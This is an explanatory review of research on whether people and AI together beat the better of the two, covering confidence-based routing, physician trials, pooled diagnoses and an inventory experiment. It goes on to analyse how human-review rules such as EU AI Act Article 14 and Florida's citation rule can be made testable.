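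Combining answers helped slightly when the researchers pooled all 3,163 test items. Sonnet scored 67.0%, unassisted people 64.6%, and a rule that took the more confident answer 67.9%. The gain of 0.9 points over Sonnet was statistically significant, but a rule that always chose the better answer would have gained 12. The average over combinations is lower partly because it compares each result with whichever source was better on that dataset. To match that standard, an organisation would have to know whether its people or its AI were better at each type of task.

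Confidence was too weak a guide for anything more ambitious. When one of Sonnet's answers was right and another was wrong, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% for the human raters when agreement among them was used as the measure of confidence.

Several rules missed about 59% of the available human corrections on tasks that involved safety or deception, compared with 3% to 4% on the others. On unsafe household instructions, for example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases. The three raters unanimously gave the right answer in those cases, but that made the two sides equally consistent, and the rule resolved ties in favour of the AI. Routing by confidence can't send an error to a person if the AI is consistently wrong.

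In a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, Shi and colleagues also tested methods that use the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. None of these methods consistently beat the better source.

### Why did one study find a clearer gain?

The three studies differ less than their main conclusions suggest, especially if one compares only routing to people without assistance.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) |
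|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Gain over the AI alone | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

Jain and colleagues' threshold may have made their result look too good, since Xu and colleagues chose theirs on separate questions. But the AI's low confidence probably also meant different things in the two studies. In the fact-checking study, people scored 71% on the sentences where the AI had low confidence, and the AI scored 60.5%. In Xu and colleagues' study, the low-confidence questions were hard for everyone, with unassisted people scoring 28% and the AI 38%. Sending those questions to people could help only if the rule also picked out the ones people got right.

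Fact-checking may suit routing because an AI's low confidence can come from problems that a person can resolve, such as two web pages that seem to conflict. But if the AI can't answer a chemistry question, a crowdworker usually can't either. Experts might do better, but all three studies used crowdworkers.

Shi and colleagues' data offer some support for this explanation. On 240 questions that required a web search, Sonnet alone scored 81.2% and people alone 80.4%, while the best routing rule scored 86.2%. This is the clearest gain in their results, and it comes from the dataset most like Jain and colleagues' task. But it is one favourable result among many comparisons, so it needs replication.

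The results on assistance are also consistent. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. In the two later studies, people also saw candidate answers or had parts of the question answered for them. Neither study tested showing people evidence without an answer, the only form of assistance that had worked. Shi and colleagues recommend trying that next, along with asking people for their own judgement first. They also recommend testing both on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

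### When the AI rater improves

A gain from adding people can disappear when a better AI becomes available. On the same 240 search questions, Gemini alone scored 89.2%, three points more than Sonnet and people together. Adding people to Gemini raised its score by at most 0.4 points, which was not significant.

Developers therefore have to repeat the comparison whenever the AI or the raters change, and each time they need reference answers more reliable than both. Jain and colleagues expect these to become harder to get. If an AI becomes as good at rating as the experts who write the reference answers, either could be wrong when they disagree. For some questions, such as moral ones, there may already be no good way to establish a reference answer.

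## Do doctors and managers working with AI beat the AI alone?

Most raters in the studies of AI output were crowdworkers, who often knew little about the questions. Physicians should have more to add to an AI's answer about a patient, and several trials have tested whether they do. One experiment has tested whether people improve on an AI's decisions when ordering a shop's stock.

### Physicians with GPT-4

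*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that later trials often build on. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. Everyone could use their normal resources, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

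Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% is rough because it comes from three runs on six cases. GPT-4 alone outscored physicians working without it by an estimated 16 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 30. The scoring also gave credit for writing out findings for and against each diagnosis, which may have favoured GPT-4 because physicians tire of writing.

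The researchers had also refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own. Of the 25 physicians with access to the chatbot, 9 had used it at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, such as physicians anchoring on their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of them.

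### Do newer models and better designs close the gap?

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tried to improve how physicians work with AI. They instructed GPT-4 to collaborate on a diagnosis and had it give either a first or a second opinion.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on complex cases of kidney disease. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Those in the AI group named up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer.

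The table compares these trials with Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, in which physicians also answered first. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the trials used different cases and scoring.

| Trial and AI model | Physicians without the AI | AI alone | Physicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 90% | 85% and 82% |
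| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout with cited sources | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |

In all four trials, physicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone, though in the last three they clearly did better with it than without it.

The kidney trial shows that poor prompting can't be the whole explanation, because nobody had to write a prompt. In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants could see the suggestion but corrected their answer in only 85 of those cases (48%).

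Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This doesn't show how often participants resisted incorrect suggestions, because the 69 seem to be all the answers that started out correct, including those where GPT-5 agreed. The published percentages imply about 270 answers in the AI group, of which 25.4%, or about 69, were correct at first.

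That 25.4% is also well below the control group's 37.2%. With the AI, participants scored 32 points higher than on their own first answers, but only 20 points higher than the control group. People who know that help is coming may put less work into their first answer, though the trial didn't test this.

In the dermatology study, the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answers were right in 608. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). The first rate is about 3 times the second. It would have had to be more than 7 times the second for the physicians to beat this AI, because the AI was right 7 times as often as it was wrong.

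Two other trials fit the pattern but are less informative here. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians, half of them using GPT-4, worked on five cases about treating and managing patients. *AI Consilium* reports, without giving scores, that the physicians with GPT-4 did better than the others but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI literacy scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without. Bentegeac and colleagues cite that result but give no score for the AI alone.

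All these trials used written cases, in which somebody had already collected and summarised the relevant facts. They may therefore overstate how well the AI would do in a clinic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Physicians might be the stronger partner more often in clinics than these trials suggest.

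### A large gain without a score for the AI

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose five cases with an internet search alone or with a search plus RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases. The 76 physicians who finished, out of 84, got 28.0% of diagnoses right with the search alone and 49.4% when they also had RaDaR, in about the same time per case. This comparison is useful, but it leaves open whether physicians with RaDaR do better than RaDaR alone.

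The trial's result is a good reason to consider RaDaR if a hospital's physicians would otherwise search the web. But the trial had no arm in which RaDaR diagnosed the same cases alone, so it can't show whether the physicians improved on RaDaR's answers or made them worse.

RaDaR's other results don't settle this, because they come from different cases and RaDaR had five guesses at each. Working alone on records from four hospitals, it included the right diagnosis among those guesses for between 48% and 84% of patients.

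RaDaR may also have made physicians more confident in their wrong diagnoses. In the trial, physicians with RaDaR reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for physicians who had only the search. The analysis was exploratory, but if the pattern is real, a hospital that rechecks only the diagnoses its physicians feel unsure about would miss more errors after introducing the AI.

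### Pooling diagnoses that nobody revises

In the trials above, a physician could ignore a correct suggestion or give up a correct answer. Pooling avoids both problems, because the physician and the AI answer separately and a fixed rule combines their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested pooling in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They took 40,762 answers that physicians had already given and asked five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

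The method has three steps:

1. Software matches each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for the same disease count as one.
2. Each diagnosis gets a score equal to its source's weight divided by its rank. More accurate sources have higher weights, which the researchers set using a separate part of the data.
3. The software adds up the scores for each diagnosis and sorts the list.

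For example, an AI with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure, in that order. They score 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. A physician with a weight of 1 lists only heart failure, which raises its score to 1.4 and moves it to the top. If the physician had listed only lung cancer, it would have scored 1 and come second to pneumonia. A physician can therefore change the top answer by supporting a diagnosis lower on the AI's list, but not by proposing one the AI didn't list.

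Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Adding one physician's answers still improved every model's results, and adding more physicians' answers improved them further.

The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed it, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. The best model listed the right diagnosis in about 66% of cases and the average physician in 51%, and at least one of the two listed it in about 76%. A list that pools the two can't do better than that. Zöller and colleagues found that the pooled list did better than the model alone, which puts its score between about 66% and 76%.

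Pooling also works well here because agreement between a physician and a model was a good sign that they were right. The vocabulary has more than 83,000 entries for disorders, so when both were wrong, they seldom named the same disease.

This is good evidence of synergy, but the gains are likely to be smaller in practice. The best model gained least from the physicians, and current models are stronger than any of the five studied. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

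Their study also had no group of physicians who saw the models' answers, so it can't show that pooling answers beats giving physicians AI advice on the same cases. *Beyond AI advice* makes that comparison using a hybrid confirmation tree, a method that brings in a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. It concludes that combining independent answers raises accuracy.

Several people working without AI can have overlapping errors too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes raised this to 70.5%, but would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been unrelated. People who had AI help during the task made more varied errors, and voting helped them more. This doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues' finding that assistance made people's errors more like the AI's, because it compares people's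 errors with one another's. (These figures don't include a score for the AI alone.)

### Ordering stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* that people and AI together did better than either alone, even though people saw the AI's answer before deciding. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game managing the stock of a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers. The game used real sales data from the clothing chain H&M. In each round, participants chose how many items to order. They earned money on each sale, paid to store unsold items and lost any sale they couldn't fill. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no leftover stock at any point.

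In the best arrangement, an algorithm, a language model and a person acted in this order:

1. The algorithm estimated demand from past sales, set a target for stock and recommended an order. It assumed that demand was stable and that every order would arrive on time.
2. The language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, saw this recommendation, the product description and the date. It recommended its own order and explained its reasons.
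3. The person saw both recommendations and the explanation, and placed the order.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Algorithm, then person | 0.466 |
| Algorithm, then language model | 0.482 |
| Algorithm, then language model, then person | 0.534 |
| Algorithm, then language model, with advice from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues treated the second row as the human alone and the third as the AI alone. The better of the two for each product averaged 0.484. The full team's 0.534 was about 10% higher, and the difference was highly significant.

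The trouser orders show what people contributed. A quarter of them never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting the missing items as on their way. Suppose the target is 200 items, the shop has 50, and an order for 100 has been lost. The algorithm recommends ordering 50, but the shop needs 150. The language model sometimes detected lost orders and sometimes followed the algorithm. In those later rounds, people ordered considerably more than it recommended. They also ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached, and they reacted to sudden changes in demand.

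### How solid is the inventory result?

The "human alone" had the algorithm's recommendation, so the experiment did not measure how well a person does without help. This probably makes synergy harder to show, since people would likely do worse without the algorithm.

However, the "AI alone" in the experiment may have been too weak a comparison. In a larger test without people, Baek and colleagues also had the language model forecast demand and the algorithm calculate the order. This worked better than the arrangement in the experiment when delivery times were fixed, as they were for the swimwear and the blazer. The experiment didn't include this combination, so people and AI together may not have beaten the best AI available for those two products.

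The result also varied by product. Baek and colleagues estimated the average gain over a stricter baseline, the higher of the AI's score and each person's own score. The gain was 0.048 for the swimwear, −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for the trousers, and only the swimwear result was statistically significant. As in the meta-analyses, choosing the higher of two noisy scores makes this baseline somewhat too high.

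Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers couldn't observe who gained from it. Instead, they calculated the minimum share of people who must have beaten their baseline. For example, if 70% of people have a baseline score of 0.5 or less, but only 40% score 0.5 or less with the language model, at least 30% must have beaten theirs. They estimated this minimum at 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers.

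The two lower estimates are weak evidence. The method picks the threshold with the largest gap, so random variation pushes the estimate up. With about 21 players in each group, the estimate could average nearly 20% even if the language model made no difference.

### Why might the results differ?

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why some produced synergy and others didn't.

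| | Physician trials | Pooled diagnoses | Inventory game | Did a study vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger alone | AI, by 15 to 40 points | Four of the five models | Nearly equal | Only by comparing five models |
| Who answered first | Physician in two trials, either in another | Neither saw the other's answer | AI | Yes |
| What only the person knew | Nothing about the case | Nothing about the case | What the product looked like | No |
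| Feedback | None in Goh and colleagues' trial | The right diagnosis after each case | Demand, deliveries and profit every round | No |

The results fit well with the idea that people add more when their own performance is close to the AI's. The inventory players were almost as good as the AI, so to improve on it they didn't need to be right as often when they overruled it as physicians working with a much stronger model did. The pooled study gives some direct support, since physicians added least to the best model. But nobody has given inventory players a much stronger AI to see whether they still improve on it.

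Researchers have tested whether it matters if the person or the AI goes first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians working with the AI did worse than the AI alone whether it gave the first opinion or the second, and the heart-sound trial found no benefit from deciding before seeing the AI's answer. In the inventory game, the AI went first and the team still beat it. People in that game did significantly better when they made the final decision on each order than when they only advised the language model every four rounds.

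No study here gave people important facts that the AI lacked. A physician at the bedside can notice that a patient is short of breath or ask another question, and a shop manager may know that a rival is closing down. People who used such facts well could achieve synergy with the AI where these experiments found none, but this remains a conjecture.

These studies also didn't test the effect of feedback, although the inventory game suggests a plausible way it could help. When an order failed to arrive, players had evidence from outside the recommendation that one of its assumptions was false, and they could correct the next order. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial could look up a disease, but they had no later test result to show whether the patient had it. Researchers could test whether feedback helps by telling some physicians the right diagnosis after each case, or by hiding deliveries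 and profits from some inventory players until the end of the game.

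## What should a requirement for human review specify?

In an experiment, researchers decide what the reviewer sees, how much time the reviewer has and what counts as a right answer. Laws and professional rules usually leave most of this open, so two organisations can follow the same rule and catch very different shares of errors.

### What two current rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Article 14 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system.

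Article 14 therefore mainly requires a person with the power to overrule the AI. It doesn't require that person to read every output or compare it with a source. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the article doesn't specify what evidence they should use. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

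Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or an amount of time per case.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The July amendments also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

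Florida's courts have a more specific rule. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing on or after 15 June 2026 represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already had to represent that they had read the document. Courts can punish a false representation with sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

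Reading the document is general review. The second representation needs verification, because nobody can tell from a brief alone whether the cases it cites exist. The rule sets a criterion but leaves the method to the signer. It doesn't mention a power to overrule the AI, but signers already have one because the document is theirs.

The words "accurately cited" matter as much as "exist". In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), the court counted at least 31 places where an amended brief cited or quoted real cases for propositions they don't contain. A reviewer who checked only that each case existed would have passed all of them. For example, the brief repeatedly cited a two-page 1983 opinion about whether a complaint had stated a valid claim to support unrelated points.

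Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal has ordered a check that would expose both kinds of error and that a lawyer can't complete by rereading the brief. After a lawyer filed a brief that cited non-existent cases, the court gave him ten days to file a copy of every real case he had cited, with the supporting passages highlighted.

### The wrong draft in *JMOR Properties*

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case before Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer said he had verified his AI's work. He had asked the court to review an order cancelling a default, which a court clerk enters against a party that hasn't responded to a lawsuit. He claimed in his petition that the court had repeatedly granted such reviews, citing one case that doesn't exist and others that didn't support the claim. The court has no jurisdiction to review such orders, as it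 held in 1979.

The court dismissed the petition on 30 June and told the lawyer to explain himself. He replied that AI software normally researches and writes his first draft, and he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done this here and removed the false citations, but then made his final edits in the wrong file and submitted the AI's original draft.

The court treated this account as an allegation. It held that filing the wrong draft would not excuse the failure to verify the citations in the document he filed, and on 12 August it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. (The decision was not yet final at that date, because he could still ask for a rehearing.)

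If the lawyer's account is true, the first missing safeguard was a link between the version he checked and the version he filed. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector risk specialist, makes this point about the case, and in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* he wants organisations to tie each approval to a specific version, so that nobody can replace the text afterwards without others noticing. A dated record of each check would also have helped the court test the lawyer's account.

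The lawyer sent the court the petition he said he had meant to file, but it still left out the controlling law. Checking the citations couldn't reveal this because it was an omission, like the missing strike in the factory draft. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the right draft, but that wouldn't catch the omission.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. The paper surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that often flags honest claimants as fraudsters. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker makes every final decision. That reassurance helps the agency adopt the algorithm without fixing it. When the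 algorithm harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker for approving the result.

The caseworker may have had little chance of preventing the harm. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green on overseers who have many cases and a tight schedule. Article 14's provision on automation bias is open to the same criticism, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI literacy still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

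Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

His evidence is stronger against general review than against verification. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who could search the full article caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers, so the conclusion that people can't oversee AI is too broad. But a policy that only requires "human oversight" doesn't ensure that reviewers have the source material or enough time to check it.

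Demanding evidence first can also lead to more mistakes, because caseworkers go on deciding alone while the agency gathers it, and they may be less accurate than the algorithm. A limited trial in which the AI's answers don't affect anyone would reduce this problem, since the agency could compare the caseworkers, the AI and the two together on the same cases. Green's proposal is also meant for governments, and a public vote on each law firm's software would be excessive. Before relying on its reviewers, though, a firm can still test whether they catch errors.

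### Reasons to keep a person without a gain in accuracy

Green explains that governments want people involved for the sake of discretion, attention to individual circumstances and due process. These reasons justify quite different roles for the person.

One reason to require human review is that a person can be held accountable. Florida can discipline a lawyer but not a language model, and the prospect of discipline gives lawyers a reason to check. This justifies making a person responsible even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. But blaming that person for an error is fair only if they could have prevented it. The lawyer in *JMOR* chose the software, designed his own procedure and could have opened every case. A caseworker with two minutes per file and no say over the algorithm is much less able to prevent errors, and responsibility should rest with whoever set those conditions.

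Contestability, the ability of people to challenge decisions about them, also justifies involving a person, even if that doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may be entitled to put their side to a person who can change the decision, even if the AI was probably right. That requires a person with real authority at the appeal stage, but it doesn't require anyone to review decisions that nobody contests.

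Accuracy also can't settle questions of judgement. When a school decides whether to expel a pupil, its staff may disagree about how much weight to give mercy, the pupil's age or the safety of others. There is no pre-set answer to score the staff or an AI against, so the finding that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two doesn't apply. A written policy can set some of these weights in advance, but someone has to judge a case individually when it has details that nobody foresaw.

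Unusual cases are a good reason to require human review only if reviewers notice serious errors that the AI can't recognise. If they do, review could reduce total harm while slightly lowering average accuracy. But people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely (the low-prevalence effect), which gives some reason to doubt that reviewers will catch these errors. An organisation that requires review for this reason should test its reviewers on rare, serious errors.

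Finally, an organisation may not know whether its people or its AI are better. Using both can then protect it against relying on the weaker one, which is a sound reason to start with a combination. That reason weakens as results come in, so the organisation should set a date for comparing the performance of people and AI.

Accountability, contestability and judgement can each justify requiring human review even if it doesn't improve results. The argument from unusual cases holds only if review reduces harm, and uncertainty about whether the person or the AI is better justifies review only until someone has measured which is.

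### A requirement that someone can test

A law firm's policy might be that "a human reviews the output" before filing. The table restates that policy as a requirement the firm could fail to meet. The numbers are invented, and a real firm would have to choose its own.

| What the policy must settle | The firm's rule |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | That every cited case exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and that the document omits no controlling law |
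| Against which source | The full opinions in a legal database, plus a fresh search on each disputed point that doesn't start from the draft |
| Who does it | A lawyer who practises in that field and didn't prepare the document |
| How much time they have | 6 minutes per case cited and 45 minutes for the search |
| What authority they have | They can stop the filing, and only a named partner can overrule them, in writing |
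| What they approve | One specific file, which is the only version the filing system will send |
| How well they must do | Catch at least 90% of planted errors and reject at most 2% of sound citations |

This rule covers both gaps in the *JMOR* case. The fresh search should find the controlling law, and the filing system would reject the wrong draft. The reviewer also has to save the supporting passage for each citation, as the Sixth District required, so that someone else can inspect the work.

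For a document citing 30 cases, the review takes 3 hours and 45 minutes. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced colleague. He argues that such a tool can still be worth using, but the organisation should count the checking work and know who does it. The organisation also needn't check all output to the same standard. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), an insurance executive's blog post for internal auditors, recommends a quick check for output such as a summary of a team discussion and careful validation for anything that feeds into a key decision. The break-even rule offers a way to decide which level of checking an output needs.

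The target catch rate and false-rejection rate depend on how accurate the AI is. If reviewers correct every error they catch but introduce an error whenever they reject a correct citation, a 90% catch rate and a 2% false-rejection rate will improve on any AI that is less than about 98% accurate.

The requirement should be different when the person is there for accountability, contestability or judgement. For benefit appeals, it might give an official 30 minutes to hear the claimant, the power to change the decision and a duty to give written reasons. The agency can record how often officials change decisions, but this doesn't measure the share of errors they catch, because a low number could mean either that the original decisions were good or that officials approve everything.

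### What do planted errors cost, and what do they miss?

To measure a reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate, someone takes a document whose citations are already verified and alters a few of them. They might invent a case, attach a real case to a claim it doesn't support, or delete the controlling decision. They keep a list of the changes and give the document to the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of alterations the reviewer finds, and the false-rejection rate is the share of untouched citations the reviewer rejects.

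A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97% (at 95% confidence). If they catch 90 of 100, the range is still about 83% to 94%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 90%, the firm would need its reviewers to catch about 96 of 100.

Suppose the firm uses a separate test set of 1,000 citations and alters 100 of them. At 10 minutes per alteration, preparation takes about 17 hours, and at 6 minutes per citation, the review takes another 100 hours. Planting the errors in copies of current work would add much less time, about 27 hours, because the reviewers have to check most of those citations anyway. That total includes a second check of the 100 altered citations in their original form. But somebody then has to move the reviewer's corrections of real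 errors into the clean copy and file that copy. According to the lawyer in *JMOR*, the false citations reached the court because two versions were mixed up.

Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. If the AI gets 1% of citations wrong, altering another 10% makes errors about eleven times as common, which probably makes them easier to find. Altering only 1% would be more realistic, but the firm would need 10,000 citations to plant 100 errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, or become more careful when they suspect a test.

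To make the test realistic, the firm should base its planted errors on mistakes that its AI has actually made. A subtle misreading of a real opinion is harder to plant than an invented case, but it is also harder to catch. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the firm can also use them to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. For example, reviewers who catch 90 of 100 planted errors and find 9 real ones have probably caught about 90% of the real errors and missed about one. If the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones, reviewers will have missed more.

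Managers should be especially cautious when interpreting results for individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors on average will miss two or more out of ten planted errors about a quarter of the time, so punishing that result would often punish bad luck. Managers should tell reviewers that errors have been planted, but not where. If most reviewers miss the same kind of error, the likely cause is the procedure, the source or the time allowed, and blaming the reviewers would repeat the problem that Green describes.

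A second lawyer can also recheck a random sample of approved citations against the original opinions. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it is inefficient when few errors remain. If one approved citation in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 will contain no errors about 82% of the time.
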